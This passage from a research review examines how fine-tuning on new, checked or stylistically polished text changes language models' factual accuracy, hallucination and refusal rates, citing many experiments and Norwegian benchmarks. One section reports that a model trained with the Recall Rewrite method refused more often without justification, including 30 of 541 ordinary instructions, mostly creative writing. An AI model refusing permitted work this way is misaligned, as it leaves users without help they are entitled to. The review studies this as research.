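Schulman would explain the damage by saying that the model learns to answer even when it lacks the fact. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, that new facts overwrite old ones. They repeated the experiment on three open models, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tracking accuracy on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this accuracy rose to 93% within two epochs as the model picked up the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained no Unknown facts.

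To find the cause, one experiment trained the model on invented places assigned to real countries. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. A million name-like places lowered its score on real places it had known by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points at every scale. This difference is evidence against two explanations. If the model had picked up a habit of answering when it doesn't know, both kinds should have done similar harm, since both were equally unknown. If it had been running out of capacity, the number of new facts should have mattered and their names should not.

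They also replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place name with random characters. With 10,000 facts per condition, forgetting was 10.3 points for the intact names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for pure identifiers. Forgetting was greater in the conditions where the base model's internal representations of the invented names more closely resembled those of real cities.

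Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation, or key, $k_x$, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by approximately

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\; k_{x_h} \rangle$$

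Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first bracket is large when $y$ is the new answer, and the second measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap. Because Bergadena and Milan have similar keys, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once Greece's score overtakes Italy's. The derivation is quite idealised. It predicts the order of the four conditions but not how much the model forgets in each. From the identifiers to the full names, average similarity to real cities rose by a little over half (0.45 to 0.71), while forgetting rose fivefold.

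If overwriting is the cause, developers can limit it. One way is to update only part of the network. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Updating only the attention layers gave these results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

| Layers updated | Unknown training facts learned (%) | Old facts retained (%) |
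|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |

Attention-only training taught the model the question format but hardly any new facts. If it were trained this way on the checked biographies, it would pick up their form but almost none of the facts it did not already know.

Self-distillation keeps the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on the full mixture with a second term in the loss:

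$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{frozen copy} \,\|\, \text{current model})$$

The second term penalises the model for drifting from the copy's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well. The team also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

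Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked inside the model for the cause. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. Through further pretraining, they taught the model facts about 2,000 of these people, so they controlled which people it knew. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as university, concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it knew. Accuracy fell less on attributes where the fine-tuning questions concerned only known people.

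The drop in accuracy came with a change in attention. In the layers where the model normally attends most to the person's name (layers 12 to 24 of 28), training on unknown people reduced that attention and left the model relying more on the surrounding words. A model that attends little to the name will tend to produce a plausible university, whoever the question is about. Dang and colleagues found that ending training with questions about known people restored the attention and most of the accuracy. When these questions made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Mixing the same questions in at random helped much less.

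Errors spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with the same meaning. The team rewrote each reasoning task, varying its meaning and vocabulary separately. Training on text about unknown people lowered scores by 25.6 points on the original task, 16.6 on tasks with similar words and a different meaning, and only 6.7 on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Verified biographies written in a house style share much of their wording with each other and with users' questions about people, so they seem likely to spread errors in this way.

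It is less certain whether weaker attention causes the errors. Forcing the attention layers' outputs to stay close to their original values reduced hallucinations on real-world questions, even though attention to the name in those questions fell further. The frozen-layer results raise the same doubt, because training only the feed-forward layers causes all of the usual damage without changing the attention layers' parameters. However, attention can still shift when the inputs to those layers change.

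Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a habit of guessing is not the main cause. This is convincing for the facts they measured, but they counted only facts the base model had reliably known. A habit of guessing should show most clearly on subjects the model never knew, such as the Portuguese engineer. Random identifiers are also easy to tell apart from names, so a model could learn to guess about "Loc_fcfb46ee" without learning to guess about real places such as Milan.

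There is direct evidence for the habit too. In a 2024 result cited by Gekhman and colleagues, Katie Kang and four co-authors found that when fine-tuned models are given questions they can't answer, they imitate the responses that the training data paired with unknown examples. The "I don't know" experiment fits this well, since it changed only the answers. Both mechanisms probably operate. Overwriting explains why a model forgets where Milan is, and the habit explains why it invents a birthplace for the engineer. Self-distillation addresses overwriting but has not been shown to affect the habit.

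### Better-sourced biographies, worse models

Whole biographies are closer to what fact-checkers produce. In a pilot study for *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base model Llama 2 7B write one set of biographies from memory and another with retrieved documents in its prompt, then trained it on one set or the other. The training biographies covered 500 people, and the test used 183 others.

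| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, document-based preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

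The document-based biographies were 16 points more accurate than the ones from memory, but the SFT model trained on them was 2.2 points less accurate than the one trained on the biographies from memory. That gap could be noise, since the test covered only 183 people and the results have no error bars. Still, the results rule out a large benefit from the more accurate training text.

In every DPO pair, the preferred biography came from the model with documents and the rejected one from the model without them. DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected text, which here included details the model could not have supplied from memory. The trained model, which had no documents, produced 11 more false claims per biography than the SFT model trained on the same document-based texts, and slightly fewer true ones. When both biographies in a pair came from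 the model's own memory and differed only in accuracy, DPO helped a little.

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers that volunteers wrote for Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection. The model scored 53.1 on biographies when prompted with five examples, but 44.7 after fine-tuning, when it made about 6 more correct claims and 13 more false ones per biography. When the researchers replaced the volunteers' answers to factual requests with the model's own, the score rose to 49.5, but on another set of knowledge-heavy questions the replacement made almost no difference (54.2 against 54.4).

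Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FANNO*, found a similar pattern while building a system that generates training data automatically. They had a model answer about 1,000 difficult requests in four ways: directly, cautiously (with permission to admit ignorance), strictly from a supplied document, or using the document where relevant. Then they fine-tuned a model on each set of answers. On TruthfulQA, the models trained on direct and cautious answers scored 47.4 and 47.3, while both models trained on document-based answers scored 42.8.

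Zhu and colleagues say the direct answers contained many fabrications, and suggest that consistent, human-like answers can improve a model even when they are false. Their data do not fully support this, because they did not report how many errors each set contained, and the documents were ordinary web pages that nobody had checked. TruthfulQA also tests popular misconceptions, so it would not detect that a model had begun to invent facts such as birthplaces.

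Some evidence from reasoning data suggests that correctness matters less than one would expect. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned models separately on 22,222 worked solutions to mathematics problems that reached the right answer and 25,778 that did not. The wrong solutions produced most of the improvement that the right ones did. But a long solution with a wrong answer can still demonstrate useful steps, such as splitting up a problem, so the result may not extend to simple factual errors such as a wrong birthplace, which contain no useful steps to learn from.

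### Cutting the text down to what the model knows

If unfamiliar facts cause the harm, developers could remove them from the training text. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, using long answers full of specialised knowledge that the human writers had looked up. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs. As they increased the proportion of these answers used in training from 10% to 100%, the share of supported claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. On WildHalu, a test about people, places and things that users ask chatbots about, it fell from 82.2% to 73.8%.

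They then removed the quarter of claims the base model was least certain about, as measured by the probabilities it gave to the words of each claim. With those claims removed, more training data made the model more truthful. It also made the answers less helpful, according to GPT-4o, which compared them under instructions to ignore whether they were true. Both effects were statistically very clear.

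Going by Gekhman and colleagues' results, the unfamiliar facts should still have been harmless after only three epochs. Long answers may be different because a model trained on them may need dozens of passes to memorise an obscure detail, but only a few to learn that a good answer is full of such details.

Wu and colleagues also tested UNIT, which leaves the expert's answer intact and adds a closing note listing the claims the model was unsure of. The trained models learned to write such notes, and in most settings the notes matched the model's own uncertainty moderately well. But the notes were nearly useless for identifying false claims, scoring between 50% and 55% on a measure where random flagging scores 50%. Even with the best possible cut-off, the underlying uncertainty measure reached only about 62%.

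Becker and colleagues questioned the base model directly, in a method they call Recall Rewrite. For each example answer:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
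5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting reply and no more than two draw a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

For Qwen 3 4B, about 79% of the claims that needed knowledge survived. None of these steps checks whether a claim is true. If the base model keeps answering "Stockholm", Recall Rewrite would delete the fact-checker's correction, "Uppsala", from the Lindqvist biography, but it would keep "Stockholm" in the uncorrected draft.

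Recall Rewrite produced the large rises in FActScore and abstentions described earlier. To test whether known claims were responsible, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same requests, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in the share of known claims among the claims that required knowledge. FActScore counts each abstention as a perfect answer, so the last column below gives the score without abstentions.

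| Known claims in training | Abstentions (of 500 biographies) | Supported claims | FActScore | FActScore without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 69.9 | about 47 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 38.7 | about 37 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 38.4 | about 38 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet one declined 214 times and another 4 times. The refusals taught a model to decline only if the other answers in its training stayed within what it knew. This is stronger evidence for a learned habit than anything in the question-and-answer experiments, and overwriting doesn't obviously explain it.

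The 50% and 0% sets also gave almost the same result. Gekhman and colleagues found that damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned, but here half as many unknown facts did almost as much harm. If that holds for other models, removing only some of the unfamiliar claims from a set of expert biographies would achieve little. However, the result comes from one small model, and the answers in the 0% set were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims against 16.5.

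Open Assistant volunteers wrote the original answers, and nobody had verified them. Some of the claims that the base model could not recall were presumably false, so cutting them would have removed some errors too. The comparison therefore can't show how much harm the unknown claims would have done if they had all been true.

The added caution also led to more unjustified refusals. On a benchmark of questions about things that don't exist, the model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after standard SFT. However, a smaller share of its refusals were justified (63% against 68%). It also refused 30 of 541 ordinary instructions, most of them requests for creative writing. Results for a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, were similar but weaker. Its FActScore on biographies rose from 35.2 to 56.6, or from about 35 to 43 when abstentions are excluded.

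Training on a model's own text, the remedy from the FLAME pilot, did no better in this comparison than standard SFT on the volunteers' answers. FLAME's supervised stage scored 33.4 on biographies and standard SFT scored 34.1, while both scored 74.4 on WildHalu. A separate reproduction, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), found that 33.4% of the claims in a model's biographies were supported after FLAME's supervised stage, compared with 35.1% before any training. The improvement that Lin and colleagues saw with a 70-billion-parameter model may depend on the model's size. The text a small model writes from memory contains little that is new to it but many errors, and training on that text reinforces them.

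Becker and colleagues therefore added a check in their method, Evidence Rewrite. The base model writes the answer, an automatic system compares each claim with Wikipedia, and only supported claims remain. The simplest version raised the share of supported claims in biographies from FLAME's 34.0% to 37.8%, but halved the number of supported claims. Asking the base model for a longer draft before the check raised the share to 42.3% and recovered some of the lost claims. Checking seems to help here when the text is already limited to things the model might know.

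### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to compare training texts that differ only in whether a professional fact-checker has checked them. Cost is one likely reason. A direct test would need thousands of passages in checked and unchecked versions, then a second round of checking to score the results. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) used no human labels because checking a model's answers by hand is slow and expensive.

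The nearest substitute uses an automatic checker. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford had three small chat models write biographies of about 7,200 people. The researchers split the biographies into claims and selected some in one of three ways: at random, by comparison with the person's Wikipedia page, or with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They kept the same number of claims each time and had another model turn them back into prose, so length and style hardly varied. They also made a version from the openings of the Wikipedia articles, processed in the same way.

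| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own text, claims checked against Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own text, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The figures are the percentage of supported claims in biographies of people outside the training set. Comparing the third row with the fourth isolates the effect of the check, which raised that percentage by 14 to 18 points. The check also raised scores by 7 to 20 points in every test on film and book plots and on medical terms. It barely changed how often Mistral abstained from writing a biography or how long its biographies were, so abstentions and length can't account for the gain there. They do account for much of the improvement over no training.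 Random selection alone raised Mistral's score from 29.6 to 53.4, mainly by cutting its biographies from 63 claims to about 12.

This is the strongest evidence so far that verification itself helps a model. The benefit extends to people the checker never looked up, and tone alone can't explain that, since the tone was the same. But a false claim in a model's own text is usually also something the model doesn't know, so the check may have worked by removing guesses. The probe's results fit that interpretation, because its selections were less accurate than the checked ones when measured against Wikipedia, yet produced better models. The probe still required some verification, since the researchers trained it on checked claims about 250 other people. The results may also be partly circular, because the same program, with Wikipedia as its source, both filtered the training claims and scored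 the results.

The Wikipedia results are less favorable to verified text. The researchers treated every claim in the Wikipedia text as true, yet training on it worked only slightly better than training on the model's own unchecked writing for Mistral, and worse for the other two models. For medical terms, the Wikipedia text did better than unchecked text with two of the three models, so the pattern isn't universal. It still matters because fact-checkers normally supply true text from outside the model.

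These substitutes cover a fact-checker's deletions much better than the corrections. In the Lindqvist biography, the checker cut the unsupported prize, and the experiments with automatic checks suggest that removing such claims helps the model with other people too. The checker also replaced Stockholm with Uppsala, a true fact that the base model would hardly ever have produced. The experiments with unknown facts suggest that adding such a fact does not help the model with the engineer and may do harm. The automatic filters only deleted text, so nobody knows what a model learns when a checker corrects a claim, adds a qualification or phones a relative.

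A direct test would therefore need at least three versions of each biography: the draft, the draft with false claims deleted, and the fully corrected text. Before training, the researchers would also have to test whether the base model already knows each correction. Otherwise, the benefit of deleting false claims and the harm of adding unfamiliar facts could cancel out, and professional checking would seem to make no difference.

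## How much of the change is tone and fluency

In the experiments with automatic checks, researchers kept tone and length nearly constant so that only accuracy could vary. Fine-tuning a base model on good human answers can change all three at once. The model starts to answer confidently, in full sentences and in a sensible order, and readers like it much better. Researchers have to measure separately whether it also gets more things right. Two papers from 2023 argued that most of the change is in style.

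### ChatGPT's manner on a smaller model

In early 2023, several teams fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by training their own imitations. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on increasing amounts of this text and measured how closely the answers resembled ChatGPT's.

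| Resemblance to ChatGPT | LLaMA before training | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

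The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which shows roughly how close an imitation could get. The models picked up tone fastest, reaching ChatGPT's level with the smallest amount of data. Their habit of making lists was still developing at the largest amount.

Training on imitation data lowered LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Crowd workers still rated the LLaMA models' answers highly, since confident writing can hide errors from a reader who doesn't know the subject. Adding more imitation data did little for accuracy on any benchmark, whereas starting from a larger base model improved it steadily.

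The drop on Natural Questions probably overstates how much the models forgot. Gudibande and colleagues scored it by exact match, so an answer counts only if it is identical to a reference answer. For the question of when the LA Dodgers last won the World Series, the reference answer is "1988". A model that has learned to chat may reply that the Dodgers last won in 1988, when they beat Oakland, and score zero. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

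The same doubt applies to the study's one clear success. Training on about 6,000 short questions and answers raised the two LLaMA models to 22% and 27%, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep those answers to a few words, so the models were also trained on the format that scores well on the benchmark. The broader finding is better supported, because the imitation models also did not improve on multiple-choice exam questions, where the wording of a reply matters much less.

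Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its habit of declining some requests along with its tone, so they produced less toxic text as training went on. A model can evidently learn when to refuse from examples that teach it few facts.

Training a model to imitate ChatGPT is an imperfect stand-in for training it on fact-checked text. Nobody had checked ChatGPT's answers, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would have repeated their mistakes. The conversations also covered whatever users chose to post. By the researchers' count, 31% of the requests asked for a piece of writing and only 16% were general questions, whereas a set of verified biographies consists almost entirely of factual claims.

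ChatGPT sounded authoritative 98% of the time, whether or not it was right, so its tone was also little help in judging whether an answer was correct. A careful biographer varies the wording with the evidence, writing "according to parish records" about one detail and leaving another unqualified, and a model has at least some chance of learning from that variation.

In another respect, the comparison may make verified text look better than it is. Gao's argument rests on a mismatch, in that ChatGPT had information that LLaMA lacked. The mismatch is larger between the model and a person with an archive and a telephone.

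### What a thousand examples can teach

*LIMA* (2023) generalized the idea that fine-tuning mainly affects manner into the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. *LIMA* used just 1,000 requests and answers, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand. The requests were chosen for variety, while the answers were kept similar in style.

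Small, well-chosen training sets come close to the results of much larger ones, but this is weak evidence that the model learned only style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) criticises the inference from "a superficial method works" to "alignment is superficial". Training on a small set can also change more than wording. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, about 2,000 examples were enough to change how often a model declined to answer.

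In the same paper, the researchers measured the superficial part directly. They extracted what they classed as superficial knowledge from an aligned model, added only that to the base model, and compared the result with the fully aligned model in mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial knowledge accounted for much of the effect of alignment, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not for all of it.

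Other researchers have looked for the changes token by token. They give the base model a request and the tuned model's answer up to some point, then see which token the base model would write next. Where the two models agree, fine-tuning has made no visible difference. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier results of this kind, which found that the changes are concentrated in the early tokens of an answer and in tokens that mark style.

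Counting tokens can mislead, so this is weaker support for the hypothesis than it sounds. Suppose the tuned model writes a biography of Lindqvist in 100 tokens, and 90 of them match the base model's top prediction. Nine of the other ten are in the opening, the linking phrases and the close. The tenth is "Uppsala", where the base model's top prediction is "Stockholm". By this count, fine-tuning left 90% of the text unchanged and nine of the ten changes are stylistic, but the tenth contains the fact-checker's entire correction.

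Counting changed tokens can also greatly understate the effect of early ones, because the base model continues from words that the tuned model chose. Suppose the tuned model begins its answer about the Portuguese engineer with "I have no reliable information", where the base model would have begun "He was born in". Once the refusal is under way, the base model would finish it in much the same words, so only the few opening tokens count as changed, even though they prevented a whole invented biography.

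*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that *LIMA* and its successors mostly tested chat, where a model can improve through largely cosmetic changes. It proposes testing abilities such as mathematics and tool use, and whether a model can learn and use knowledge from after its pretraining ended. Lambert similarly objects that heavy post-training keeps improving performance on many tasks well beyond a thousand examples.

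This dispute is partly about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" had no agreed definitions, so supporters and critics could each choose a reading that suited them. The paper builds a stricter definition on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. Under this definition, the question is how much information a base model needs, beyond its weights, to perform a task well. The researchers measured this for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

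If the base model gives "Uppsala" a probability of 2% when writing a biography, supplying that fact takes −log₂ 0.02, or roughly 5.6 bits. A thousand biographies with ten such facts each would take about 56,000 bits, and the total grows with every new person. An instruction to write soberly and name the source fits in a few hundred bits, however many people the model writes about.

Even if the hypothesis is right that fine-tuning adds little information, the little it adds could be either a tone or a habit of truthfulness. An instruction to leave out whatever one isn't sure of is as short as an instruction to adopt a tone, and a model that can already tell when it is unsure might need very little training to become more truthful.

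### What newspapers taught a Norwegian model

Both 2023 papers concern fine-tuning, and neither used professional journalism. The closest large test of news text covered pretraining and is reported in *The Mímir Project* (2024), by the National Library of Norway. Norwegian rights-holders had demanded payment for the use of their work in AI training, and in late 2023 the government asked the library to find out what copyrighted text contributes to a model. The library and two universities trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each.

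One model, trained from scratch on a base corpus of 40 billion words, served as the starting point. The researchers continued its pretraining separately on nine collections of copyrighted text, among them 9 billion words of newspapers. The newspapers raised its overall score by an average of 6.37%, almost as much as a corpus containing all the copyrighted material did (6.73%). The project's scores for individual skills show how uneven the gain was:

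| Skill | Base model | After newspapers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.28 | 58.16 | +19.88 |
| Translation | 41.55 | 52.85 | +11.30 |
| World knowledge | 41.10 | 41.55 | +0.45 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.51 | 48.04 | −5.47 |

The Norwegian-language tests cover grammar, punctuation and idioms. The model learned a good deal of this from newspapers, but the scores show no sign that it also became more truthful. This fits Kalai and Vempala's distinction between facts one can work out from rules and facts one can't. The model can learn more about comma rules from every article, but reading one person's birthplace doesn't help it predict another's.

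The results for fiction are further evidence that a model picks up the style of its sources. Training on novels and stories made the model's writing more varied, but it led to worse grammar and punctuation than any other collection and lowered the overall score by 1.40%. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist, who uses few full stops.

Professional editing alone can't explain the fall in fairness and truthfulness, because training on nonfiction books, which also go through editors, raised that score to 56.51. Comparing the newspaper and nonfiction models with each other is fairer than comparing either with the base model, because both trained for the same 10,000 extra steps, which added about 16% to the base model's 64,000. Their scores may differ because newspapers report what people say, including things that aren't true, while nonfiction books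 more often explain their subject in the author's own voice, but nobody has tested this.

The score is hard to interpret because it combines two properties. The project's evaluation code, NbAiLab's *mimir-evaluation-suite*, groups three tests under fairness and truthfulness: a bias test that compares the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, and two versions of a truthfulness test, NorTruthfulQA. If the three count equally, a drop of 16.4 points on the bias test alone would lower the average by 5.47 points without changing the truthfulness results. The combined score therefore can't establish that newspapers made the model less truthful.

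NorTruthfulQA also measures something narrower than accuracy in biographies. Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues (2025), in *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian*, describe it as a Norwegian adaptation of TruthfulQA, with about 1,000 questions that invite myths and misconceptions. One asks what happens to your nose if you tell a lie. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the answer to which it gives the highest probability. In the open version, it writes its own answer, and Mikhailov and colleagues score this by ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest run of words that an answer and a correct reference share in the same order, allowing gaps:

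$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Here $L$ is the number of shared words, and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts. In English translation, the reference answer to the question about the nose is "Nothing in particular happens to your nose if you lie". The false answer "Your nose grows if you lie" shares five words with it and scores 10/16, or 0.63. The true answer "No change at all" scores zero. Each answer keeps its highest score against any correct reference, which helps when a question has several, but the measure still rewards wording that matches a reference. Mímir probably used the same scoring, and if so, even its truthfulness result partly reflects style.

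The flat world-knowledge score needs similar caution. It comes from elementary science questions, such as whether a marshmallow is softer than steel, and from quizzes by the public broadcaster NRK, which include the meaning of "læsta" in northern Norwegian dialect (woollen socks). A model could learn thousands of facts about local politics and football from nine billion words of newspapers without doing better on either test. A change of 0.45 is also too small to interpret, because the researchers kept each model's best result across several prompts for every task.

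Other weaknesses of the study come from its design and its six-month deadline:

- The base corpus already contained some newspapers, which the library could use under earlier agreements, so the experiment measured the effect of more news, not of any news.
- The researchers gave every collection the same amount of training, which meant going through the newspapers about twice but the smallest collections more than five times.
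- The newspaper pieces averaged only about 190 words. Many were probably notices or short items, not reported articles.
- Newspapers don't check every statement before printing it, and they carry opinion columns and readers' letters alongside the news, so most of this text would not count as verified text.

The project's main models gave mixed results. Of those trained from scratch, the model trained with copyrighted material ranked higher for fairness and truthfulness than the one trained without it. The order was reversed for the models built on Mistral 7B, an existing and mostly English model. The National Library of Norway writes in its commentary that the Mistral-based model with copyrighted material did better, but its own table ranks that model lower.

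### A wider pattern in Norwegian models

The same tests exist for other models, with truthfulness reported separately. *NorEval* (2025) compared 19 models on 24 Norwegian datasets. Several of the models are general models given further training for Norwegian or related languages, so one can compare each with the model it came from. Scores run from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect).

| Original model → adapted model | Norwegian language | World knowledge | Truthfulness |
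|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B → NorwAI-Mistral-7B | 23.4 → 47.2 | 43.5 → 39.5 | 46.0 → 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B → NorMistral-7B-warm | 23.4 → 59.2 | 43.5 → 38.7 | 46.0 → 31.6 |
| Llama 3 8B → AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 28.4 → 51.0 | 50.9 → 54.8 | 34.0 → 31.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B → NorMistral-11B | 26.3 → about 43 | 55.0 → 64.7 | 29.7 → 23.4 |

In all four pairs, the model became much better at Norwegian but did worse on truthfulness. Knowledge fell in two pairs and rose in two, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model with more practice in Norwegian is also better at continuing a question the way a Norwegian with a common misconception would. The multiple-choice results in Mikhailov and colleagues are consistent with this. Unadapted Mistral 7B answered 74.6% of the questions correctly in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, while NorMistral-7B-warm answered 55.5%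 correctly.

This makes the newspaper result look less specific to journalism. It doesn't fully explain the result, because nonfiction books are also in Norwegian and had the opposite effect. The Mímir base model had also learned Norwegian from the start, unlike the models in the table.

Fine-tuning on instructions had no consistent effect on truthfulness. *NorEval* tested five models with and without this fine-tuning. With it, truthfulness scores fell in three models and rose in two. AI Sweden's Llama model fell from 31.4 to 12.3, and Mistral Nemo rose from 29.7 to 42.7. World knowledge scores rose in four of the five, usually by only a few points. Different teams trained these models on different data, so the cause of each change is unclear. The results are still evidence against the idea that this fine-tuning reliably makes a model more truthful, or that it reliably improves only its tone.

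*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested the opposite change, removing the websites of 1,158 news publishers from a pretraining corpus, and also found little effect on the model's general knowledge scores. The paper suggests that the facts in news articles also reach a model through republished copies and other sources. In a broader comparison, training only on text from sites that permit crawling made models less able to withstand deliberately falsified information. That comparison excluded every kind of site that had opted out, so it doesn't show what the news publishers contributed.

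If a publisher's archive were removed from the training data, republished copies would preserve the news that a prime minister had resigned, but probably not the birthplace of a hydrologist whom one local paper profiled once. Individual documents matter more for rare facts like the hydrologist's birthplace. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers added or removed pretraining documents relevant to particular facts. Adding documents consistently helped the model learn those facts and removing them hindered it, though adding them didn't guarantee learning and removing them didn't always prevent it. Benchmarks of general knowledge can miss such effects almost entirely, so an archive may be valuable for its rare facts even if removing it doesn't change the average score.

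### Better wording or better recall

If fine-tuning changes only style, we should expect a different effect on accuracy than if it draws out knowledge the model already has. People often treat these two claims as equivalent. Both imply that fine-tuning adds few new facts, and *LIMA*'s discussion of choosing among formats could fit either.

Suppose the Portuguese engineer was born in Porto, and the base model answers "Porto" to four out of ten differently worded questions. If training on verified biographies changes only style, the model will still name Porto about four times in ten, in better prose. If training helps the model recall facts it has already learned, it might name Porto eight or nine times in ten, even though none of the verified biographies mentioned him.

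Gudibande and colleagues belong in the second camp, despite how others have used their results. They describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge, and they share Schulman's worry about using it to add new knowledge. Their evidence that imitation models learn style without substance comes from training on a broad mixture of conversations, few of which taught the models to recall facts.

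Gekhman and colleagues' experiments separate the two claims more clearly, because their training sets shared a format and differed only in how well the base model knew the answers. Training on half-known facts worked better than training on well-known ones, and style can't explain the difference, since both models learned to give the same kind of short answer. The models also still failed almost all the test questions whose answers the base model didn't know, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly improves access to stored facts. Style can't explain the gains from the automatic checks on biographies either.

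Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always change only style. But a developer should still expect only a change in style from training on polished answers that nobody selected with the model's knowledge in mind. Gudibande and colleagues raised the share of answers that sounded authoritative from 57% to 99% with only 20 million tokens of unchecked text, so a model that sounds more reliable after training on fact-checked biographies may have sounded just as reliable without the fact-checking.

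## Whether truthfulness learned on some topics carries over to others

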